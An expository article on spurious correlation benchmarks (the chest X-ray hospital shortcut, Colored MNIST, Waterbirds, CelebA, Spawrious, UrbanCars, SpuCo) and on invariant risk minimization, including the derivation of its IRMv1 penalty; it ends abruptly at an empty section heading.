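# Spurious correlation benchmarks and the testing of invariant learning in images and text

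## Shortcuts, environments and what these benchmarks measure

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on it can score well on data resembling its training set and fail when the link weakens or reverses. Spurious correlation benchmarks are datasets with a misleading feature that researchers know in advance and often add themselves. This lets them change how the feature relates to the label at test time and measure how far accuracy falls. Much of the work with these benchmarks concerns invariant learning, a family of training methods meant to identify relationships that stay the same across data sources.

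### A pneumonia classifier and its hospitals

A well-known failure of this kind comes from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

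Much of the gap comes from a difference in prevalence. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital, which suggests differences in equipment and image processing. Within Mount Sinai, two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images without error.

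Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate the same but varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

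The case is somewhat less clear-cut than retellings suggest. Internal performance beat external performance in only three of five comparisons on the natural data, and the Indiana set had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures have wide error margins. Of the three networks trained on the natural data, the pooled one also had the highest Indiana AUC (the single-hospital networks scored 0.725 and 0.756). In that comparison, the shortcut mostly inflated the internal score. Later work on the same task does support the concern that shortcuts can hurt external performance. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) improved performance at outside hospitals by making a classifier insensitive to one confounder, the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

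In this example, the *core feature* is the appearance of the lungs, because its relationship to the label defines the intended task. The *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is whatever in the image reveals which hospital it came from. Each hospital is an *environment*, a data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A *group* is the set of examples with the same label and the same spurious feature, such as the 1,353 pneumonia-positive images from NIH. New images from the two training hospitals are *in-distribution*, and the Indiana images are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

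Nothing in the pixels makes a feature spurious. If the task were to sort X-rays by hospital, the metal token would be a perfectly good core feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, count a correlation as spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a compact formal version. Let $y$ be the class label and $b$ a second label for the shortcut, with core features $x_c$ and spurious features $x_s$. Then

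$$P(x_c, x_s, y, b) = P(x_c \mid y)\,P(x_s \mid b)\,P(y, b),$$

where $y$ and $b$ depend on each other in the training data and are independent in the test data. Waterbirds look the same as before, and so do lakes; only the frequency with which they occur together has changed.

### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the pooled training examples. The technical name is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and for a model with parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$ it amounts to

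$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The formula does not distinguish core from spurious features. If a shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of the examples, a rule that uses only the shortcut is 95% accurate, and the examples that contradict it have only 5% of the weight in the average.

Where the core feature is itself an imperfect guide, the shortcut is worth using even with unlimited data. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$ with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces $X_2$ with added noise of variance 1. The least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both is

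$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

The weight on $X_2$ is about 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. ERM on the pooled data therefore gives $X_2$ a large weight, because doing so minimizes the average training error. But $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, so in a new environment where something else sets $X_2$, the error of the ERM predictor can grow without limit, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ still works.

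Networks also take shortcuts even when these predict the label *less* well than the core feature does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed less often but had a larger scale in the input. When the shortcut agreed 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale, networks relied on it much more than the statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear models. It also appeared in images where the colour of a large circle competed with the colour of a small square. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the object in front of them, so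 availability may partly explain why networks rely on them.

Theory partly explains why networks learn shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on a combination of two inputs (the core feature), while a third input (the shortcut) agrees with the label on most examples. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies this majority of examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority, where the shortcut disagrees with the label. The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, they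 give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, but without forgetting the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total description length with a model $p$ is $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, where $L(p)$ is the length of the model, $N$ is the number of examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct its errors. With few examples, $L(p)$ dominates and the learner favors a simple shortcut. As $N$ grows, a more complex model based on the core feature can shorten the total if it predicts better. A still larger sample from the same sources can replace one shortcut with another, because the learner may move on to intricate cues that reveal the environment if those improve prediction further.

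How easily a model learns a shortcut also depends on the training procedure and the strength of the correlation. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimizers, SGD and the newer Muon, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the label rose. This makes the two explanations of shortcut learning hard to distinguish in practice, because a stronger correlation both lowers the loss more and is quicker to learn.

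### The two test designs

A held-out sample from the training distribution cannot reveal whether a model has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. A small network does very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changes. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the training classes, so only a test set in which these cues point to different classes can show which rule the network has learned.

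One design uses several training environments in which the shortcut has different strengths, and a test environment in which it reverses. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with the example of cows and camels. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Suppose camels appear in desert at the same rates, and the background matches the animal in only 10% of the test pictures. A classifier that uses only the background then scores 80% and 90% in training and 10% in the test, while one that uses the animal's shape scores about the same in all three environments. Colored MNIST, which uses tinted handwritten digits, is the standard benchmark of this type.

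The variation between training environments matters as much as the reversal. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the training data that the background is unreliable, and shuffling the two sets together removes it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that the same paper proposes, therefore needs the environments kept separate. The formal goal is to minimize the worst risk over all environments that could occur, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. No benchmark can sample all of those environments, so in practice one reversed environment represents the rest.

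The other design has a single training set with rare groups that contradict the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The score is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups.

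An invented example shows why the average will not do. Suppose that 95% of the test images agree with the shortcut and 5% contradict it, and that a model gets 99% of the former and 60% of the latter right. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 97.05\%.$$

On a two-class task, the first model's 60% accuracy on the minority is not much better than chance. A second model with 96% accuracy on the majority and 90% on the minority averages 95.7%, so a leaderboard sorted by average accuracy would rank it below the first, although its minority error rate is a quarter as large. These figures are invented, but published results are similar. Sagawa and colleagues report that networks trained with ERM averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but had 60.0% accuracy in the worst group. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and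 worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, which is below chance for two classes.

Worst-group accuracy is imprecise when the worst group is small. If 50 images in a test set of 1,000 contradict the shortcut, a measured accuracy of 60% on those 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two methods is then weak evidence that one is better.

### What a high score can and cannot show

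If a test population mixes the same groups in new proportions, a model's accuracy on it cannot fall below its worst-group accuracy, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. A model with 90% accuracy in its worst group will therefore keep at least 90%, sampling error aside, even if the correlation reverses completely. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument, stated for losses, when they define their training objective. A high score in a reversed environment is weaker evidence of robustness to such shifts, because it is an average and can hide low accuracy in a small group.

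The guarantee assumes that the images within each group do not change. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays whose AUC was 0.76 on one dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution almost a year later. Because the hospital was the same, a test for reliance on hospital markings would not have predicted the drop. Passing a test for one shortcut also does not rule out reliance on another. In the stars-and-moons example, a network that counts white pixels would pass a test that only moves the shapes around.

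Results for training methods do not transfer reliably between benchmarks either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies across benchmarks in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. A Waterbirds score is evidence of how a method handles bird backgrounds, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on images from hospital scanners.

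These tests miss some shortcuts because the shortcuts hold in every environment included. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. X-rays often show the tube, and a network could learn to detect it instead of the collapse. Such a network might do well at many hospitals, since they all use chest tubes, but miss emergency department patients who have not yet received one.

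## Building an image benchmark with a known shortcut

A shortcut like the chest tube goes unnoticed when it is correlated with the label in all the available data. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by choosing a shortcut that they can insert, or at least annotate, in every image. Their datasets differ in how much the designers controlled the shortcut and in how closely the images resemble those that people need to classify.

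### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has the most control and the least realism. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$, which the model has to predict.
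3. Set a colour code $z$ equal to $y$, then flip it with probability $p^e$.
4. Colour the digit red if $z = 1$ and green if $z = 0$.

Only $p^e$ differs between environments. It is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

A classifier that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour predicts the preliminary label, which matches the final label 75% of the time in all three environments. A classifier that uses only colour is right with probability $1 - p^e$, which is 80% and 90% in the two training environments (85% on average) and 10% at test.

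Combining the two cues does not raise training accuracy above 85%. Suppose the digit points to one label and the colour to the other. With the environments pooled and the two labels equally common, the odds that the colour is right are

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 1.9.$$

The most accurate rule therefore always follows the colour, even when the digit indicates a different label. The digit only helps to judge how certain a prediction is.

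The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM came close to this rule, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Their training accuracy was above 85%, so they had probably memorized some of the flipped labels, and their test accuracy was above 10%, so they made some use of shape. Networks trained on grayscale copies scored 73.0% at test, and IRM scored 66.9%. A test score further above 75% than sampling error could explain would be suspicious, because a model can only reach it by associating each colour with the opposite of its usual label in training, and nothing in the training environments supports that.

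### Why the labels are noisy

The benchmark needs the 25% label noise because it makes colour a better predictor than shape on the training data. If the digit determined the label exactly, a network could reach zero training error from shape alone, and colour would add nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this case in the dialogue that closes their paper. When some predictor makes no errors in any environment, minimizing the training error is a reasonable way to look for it, although it may take data from many environments. A network might still prefer colour because colour is easier to extract, as in the availability experiments of Hermann and colleagues, but that failure would come from the training procedure rather than the ERM objective.

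With a noise rate of $\eta$, shape alone is right with probability $1 - \eta$, so colour, which is right 85% of the time on average, is the better cue only if $\eta$ is above 0.15. At 10% noise, the odds in the calculation above fall to about 0.6, and the most accurate rule follows the digit. At 25% noise, colour is the better cue even in the first training environment, where it is right only 80% of the time.

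The order of the steps matters too. The colour copies the label *after* the noise, so it carries information about which labels were flipped. If the designers had coloured the images according to the preliminary label, colour would match the final label in only

$$0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 67.5\%$$

of cases, and to a classifier that had already read the digit it would add no information at all. Anyone who adapts this recipe to other data can easily get this wrong, and the result is a dataset on which ERM has little reason to fail.

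The noise also limits how far results on the benchmark apply to ordinary photographs. A character in the dialogue observes that human annotators often label images almost deterministically, in which case ERM has a good chance of succeeding. Colored MNIST is closer to problems where the core feature leaves real doubt about the label, such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. Its simplicity also favours some rivals of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every environment. Methods that match the distribution of features within each label could therefore in principle do as well as IRM here, though they would fail if the digits varied. A designer who wants to distinguish the two approaches has to vary the digits as well as the colours.

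### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to get similar control over photographs. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), in which each photograph comes with a species name and a mask that marks the bird's pixels. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as grebes and mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. Oceans and natural lakes served as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. They did this for every bird, including those placed on a matching background, so traces of the pasting do not show whether the bird and background match.

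In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists all four groups, and the sizes agree with both of those figures:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
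| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

It is safer to identify these groups by description than by number. *ExMap* (2024) numbers them from 0, starting with landbirds on land, while *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) numbers them from 1, starting with waterbirds on water.

Land backgrounds are a stronger cue than water backgrounds. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of images with a land background, while waterbirds appear in only 85.2% of those with a water background, because there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Waterbirds on land therefore contradict the stronger cue and have the fewest examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that models large enough to fit all the training data had their highest test error on this group.

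Because waterbirds are scarce in general, it is hard to say how much of the error comes from the background and how much from that scarcity. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared specialized methods with balancing the classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples. Balancing matched the best published results on the datasets commonly used to measure worst-group accuracy. A new benchmark with classes of equal size would remove class scarcity as an explanation for the error.

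Sagawa and colleagues set aside a random 20% of CUB's official training images for validation and kept its official test set. In both sets, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 60% on that group has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the test set had kept the 95% skew, the group would have had about 64 images and a standard error of about 6 points. Because of the even split, a plain average over the test images does not estimate in-distribution accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

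Anyone who rebuilds the dataset should check the species list. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a list that labels the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although none is a seabird or waterfowl under the definition above. The same list labels the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. The likely cause is a text search for "tern" that also matched "Eastern" and "Western".

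Waterbirds has a single training set, so IRM has no environments to compare. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) solves this with a variant that has two training environments, in which the background predicts the label to different degrees, and a balanced test environment. But the training environments are small, with only 298 and 250 images for distinguishing nine species of waterfowl from nine species of landbird.

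### CelebA, where the correlation was already there

In CelebA the correlation comes from the photographs as collected. Sagawa and colleagues used its existing annotations for blond hair and gender, and kept the official training, validation and test sets. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

These numbers show a rather different shortcut from the one in Waterbirds. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, while one that never predicted blond would be right on 85%. Gender is informative mainly for men, 98% of whom are not blond. A model can therefore do badly on blond men because it relies on gender, because blond hair is uncommon in the dataset as a whole, or for both reasons.

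The groups may also differ in ways that nobody chose. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues note that in real datasets one group can have more label noise than another. If annotators were less consistent about which men count as blond, accuracy on that group would be low even for a model that did not use gender. A researcher can paste a Waterbirds bird onto a different background and see whether the prediction changes, but CelebA has no version of each face with only the gender changed.

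The designers also could not make more images of the rare group. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so ERM's worst-group accuracy of 41.1% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. CelebA is still useful because its correlation was not deliberately built into the data, and a method that works only on pasted backgrounds may fail on it.

### Generated photographs

Image generators let researchers make realistic pictures with full control over the background. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to produce 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location. They filled a prompt template with random values for the breed, fur colour, pose, location and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked important keywords such as "dog". A caption that mentions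 a dog does not confirm its breed, so some labelling errors may remain.

Half of the benchmark uses *one-to-one* correlations, in which each breed has its own background. In the easy version, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other show a desert, and the rest show a beach. The other breeds have different main backgrounds but share the beach. At test, every bulldog stands on dirt, which was the Labradors' main background in training. A classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong.

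Lynch and colleagues intend the change from 97% to 87% to let methods such as IRM detect that the background is unreliable, but the probability of each breed *given the background* is the same in both environments. In each, every desert picture shows a bulldog, and a beach picture is equally likely to show any of the four breeds. IRM identifies unreliable features by changes in their relationship to the label, as in Colored MNIST, where a given colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In this half of Spawrious, only the frequency of the backgrounds changes.

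Methods that penalize differences in the distribution of features can respond to such a change. The published scores are consistent with this. With a small pretrained network, CORAL, one such method, averaged 70.8% across the whole benchmark, against 63.1% for ERM and 60.6% for IRM. The gap may have other causes, but a low IRM score on Spawrious is weak evidence against invariance as a principle. A designer can avoid the problem by pairing every class with every background in training, at rates that differ between environments.

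The other half of Spawrious has *many-to-many* correlations, which link a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches in the first training environment and in snow in the second, while Labradors and corgis are on mountains and then in the desert. The background identifies the pair but not the breed, so the network has to learn something about the dogs to do well even in training. It can still use the background to narrow the choice from four breeds to two. At test, the two pairs exchange backgrounds. ERM with the same small network scored 47.0% on this version and 65.7% on the hard one-to-one version; guessing would score 25% on either.

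Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty levels have no theoretical basis. For most of the levels, they randomly searched 20 combinations of breeds and backgrounds, then chose the final splits based on the accuracy of a standard ERM classifier. The levels therefore reflect difficulty for that kind of classifier, and their ranking may not hold for a network with different pretraining.

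### More than one shortcut

Each of these datasets has one designated shortcut, but ordinary photographs have many, so a method can pass a test for one shortcut by switching to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced two benchmarks to detect this.

The task in UrbanCars is to classify cars as urban, which includes sedans and hatchbacks, or country, which includes trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban scene, such as an alley, or a country scene, such as a forest road, and placed an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images in a training set of 7,989.

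Worst-group accuracy is not very informative here because both cues usually mislead in the worst group, so the score does not show which one the model used. Li and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy drops from its in-distribution value when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. For example, a hypothetical method might cut the background drop from 20 points to 5 but increase the object drop from 10 to 25. It would look successful on Waterbirds, but the UrbanCars metrics would show that it relies less on the background and more on the object.

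Li and colleagues found this pattern in many existing methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts. When a method corrects for the background, the object remains an easy cue that matches the label 95% of the time. The network can then lower its training loss by relying more on the object, which probably explains the pattern.

ImageNet-W tests whether models rely on a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in the image classification dataset ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points.

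Not all of that drop is due to the shortcut. The probability that the ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points on average, so most of its new errors went to other classes, probably because the overlay covers or disturbs the object. The carton images are better evidence, because the ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points even though covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognize. Even CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images and tested here without any training on ImageNet, gained 12 to 16 points on these images.

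The same results include an example of one shortcut growing as another shrinks. A ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in random artistic styles, a technique meant to reduce reliance on texture, gained 52 points on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 for the standard network. The evidence is mixed because its overall accuracy started lower but fell by less (17.3 points against 26.7).

### Larger and more natural sets

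In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) observe that Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes and a shortcut that networks learn very early in training. Their SpuCo datasets are not limited to two classes or to shortcuts learned that early.

SpuCoAnimals consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no animals pasted onto new backgrounds. The classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds correlate with land or water, and the dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. Each class has 10,500 training images, with 20 in the usual setting for every one in the unusual setting. Selecting from a large collection yields natural images with a chosen correlation strength, a combination that neither Waterbirds nor CelebA offers. But as with CelebA, the designers cannot rule out other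 differences between the groups. For example, dogs photographed on a couch may be closer to the camera or more often asleep.

Leakage is also a risk, because many researchers start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and that pretraining may have included the test images and their labels. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues used a CLIP network for their own datasets.

SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles of object and background. The label is the type of place (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure), and the shortcut is an object in the scene that Joshi and colleagues made with an image generator. For example, recreational places usually contain sports equipment, and residential ones usually contain fruit or vegetables. All 16 combinations occur in training, but 98.5% of each class is in its majority group and 0.5% in each of the other three. The paper's text gives 28,092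 training images per class, but its table gives that number for the whole set, so researchers who need exact group sizes would have to count the files.

The dataset has two versions, which are identical except for the inserted object. In one, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the other, it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn this more varied shortcut. ERM's worst-group accuracy was higher with the varied shortcut (29.3%) than with the golf ball alone (21.9%), but the varied shortcut caused more trouble for methods that try to infer the groups from early mistakes. A paired design like this is the cleanest way to study one property of a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues concede that they could not run a similarly controlled comparison of different numbers of classes or groups, because changing those numbers inevitably changes other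 properties of the data.

### Choosing among the designs

A useful check on any design is to calculate what a classifier would score if it used nothing but the shortcut. For the datasets above, the group proportions give these approximate figures:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 80% and 90% | 10% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 95% | 50% |
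| CelebA | Gender | 55% | 50% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one (easy) | Background | 98% and 90% | 0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Background | 50% | 0% |
| UrbanCars | Background or object | 95% each | 50% each |
| SpuCoAnimals | Background | 95% | 50% |
| SpuCoSun | Object | 98.5% | 25% |

The shortcut must be strong enough in the training data for ERM to fail, or other methods will have nothing to improve. Its strength depends on more than correlation, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues show with simulated data. They generated 3,000 training points with core and spurious features, and trained models of different sizes while giving every group equal weight. When 90% of the points were in the majority groups and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models did better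 than small ones when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious features were noisy enough to be less informative than the core ones. A shortcut with a 95% correlation may therefore cause no failure if it is faint.

Testing several correlation strengths is better than picking one. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) rebuilds Waterbirds with correlations from 70% to 100%. The number of training images with waterbirds on land falls from 370 at 70% to 96 at 90% and 8 at 99%, so strengthening the correlation also reduces the number of counterexamples. A 95% correlation leaves about 240 counterexamples in a dataset the size of Waterbirds but 5,000 in a dataset of 100,000 images, and the larger dataset is probably much easier to learn from. To separate the two effects, a designer would also have to vary the size of the training set.

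A designer can weaken or reverse the shortcut's correlation with the label in the test set. Reversal produces the most severe failures and suits benchmarks that give each environment a single score. But a single score can hide poor performance on one group, so a balanced test set scored group by group is the better default when the designer can produce enough images of every group. Anyone can still calculate the reversed score from the group scores.

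When the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, some groups are missing from the training set. This happens in real datasets, such as the skin-lesion photographs used in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), where coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. To test whether models relied on the patches, the researchers had to add them to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing.

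Missing groups make a benchmark harder because the training data may no longer determine the right answer. In the many-to-many half of Spawrious, a rule that uses only the dog makes no training errors in either environment, but neither does a rule that uses the background to choose a pair of breeds and the dog to choose within the pair. No amount of data from those environments can separate the two rules, so a method that succeeds does so because of its architecture, pretraining or some other built-in preference. Such a test is worth running when the real application also lacks the missing group. For comparing methods that learn from counterexamples or from differences between environments, it is better to include at least a few images of every group.

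A single shortcut is enough to test whether a method can remove a known cue. Adding more makes the test closer to real photographs, but images in which every shortcut is wrong quickly become rare. If each of $k$ independent shortcuts is right 95% of the time, all of them are wrong in only $0.05^k$ of the images. With three shortcuts, that is about one image in a training set of 8,000.

Injecting a shortcut lets the designer change one feature and leave the rest of the image alone, so a change in the prediction can be attributed to that feature. A shortcut that occurs naturally in the data shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but other differences between the groups can produce the same low score. ImageNet-W and the skin-lesion test combine the two approaches by taking a shortcut found in real training data and adding it to test images. This requires a shortcut that can be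 added convincingly, which is easy for a watermark or a coloured patch and much harder for a person's gender.

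## Training an invariant predictor

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label more often in one training environment than in the other. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this difference as evidence that colour is unreliable.

### The objective

IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination $w \circ \Phi$ an invariant predictor if the same $w$ minimizes the risk in every environment, so that refitting the classifier to any one environment would not improve it there. Among the predictors with this property, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total risk:

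$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average label at each value of the features. The constraint therefore amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

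for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both $e$ and $e'$. Digit shape satisfies this in Colored MNIST, because 75% of the digits from 5 to 9 have label 1 in both environments. Colour does not, because about 80% of the red images have label 1 in one environment and 90% in the other. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) notes that with cross-entropy the constraint reduces to a statement of conditional independence: given the features, the label does not depend on the environment. This holds only if $w$ can be any function at all, a condition that the practical version of IRM drops.

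The problem has two levels, which makes it very hard to solve. The outer level searches over representations, and checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is allowed requires minimizing over classifiers separately in every environment. Each small change to $\Phi$ changes all of those inner solutions. Nobody has an efficient way to solve the problem exactly when $\Phi$ is a deep network.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

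Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, can lead gradient descent away from the invariant solution. In their regression example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. If the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, the invariant solution is $c = 0$. As $c$ shrinks, the least-squares classifier gives the second feature a weight proportional to $1/c$. The distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, then drops to zero at exactly $c = 0$.

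The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is a better measure. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, changes smoothly with $c$, and requires no inner minimization to compute.

One loophole remains. A network could make its features a thousand times smaller and its classifier weights a thousand times larger. The predictions would stay the same, but the gradient would shrink. Arjovsky and colleagues close this loophole by fixing the classifier, and they prove that for linear predictors a single constant, $w = 1.0$, is enough. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and the objective becomes IRMv1:

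$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

When a classifier outputs logits (log-odds), multiplying them all by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction more confident, and multiplying by a number slightly below 1 makes every prediction less confident. The gradient in the penalty is zero if neither change would lower the loss in that environment. IRMv1 therefore tests only the overall level of confidence in each environment, whereas the original constraint rules out improvement by any classifier.

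In practice, the gradients come from mini-batches, small random samples of the training data. Squaring a noisy gradient overestimates the true square on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate mini-batches of the same environment.

### Two bits by hand

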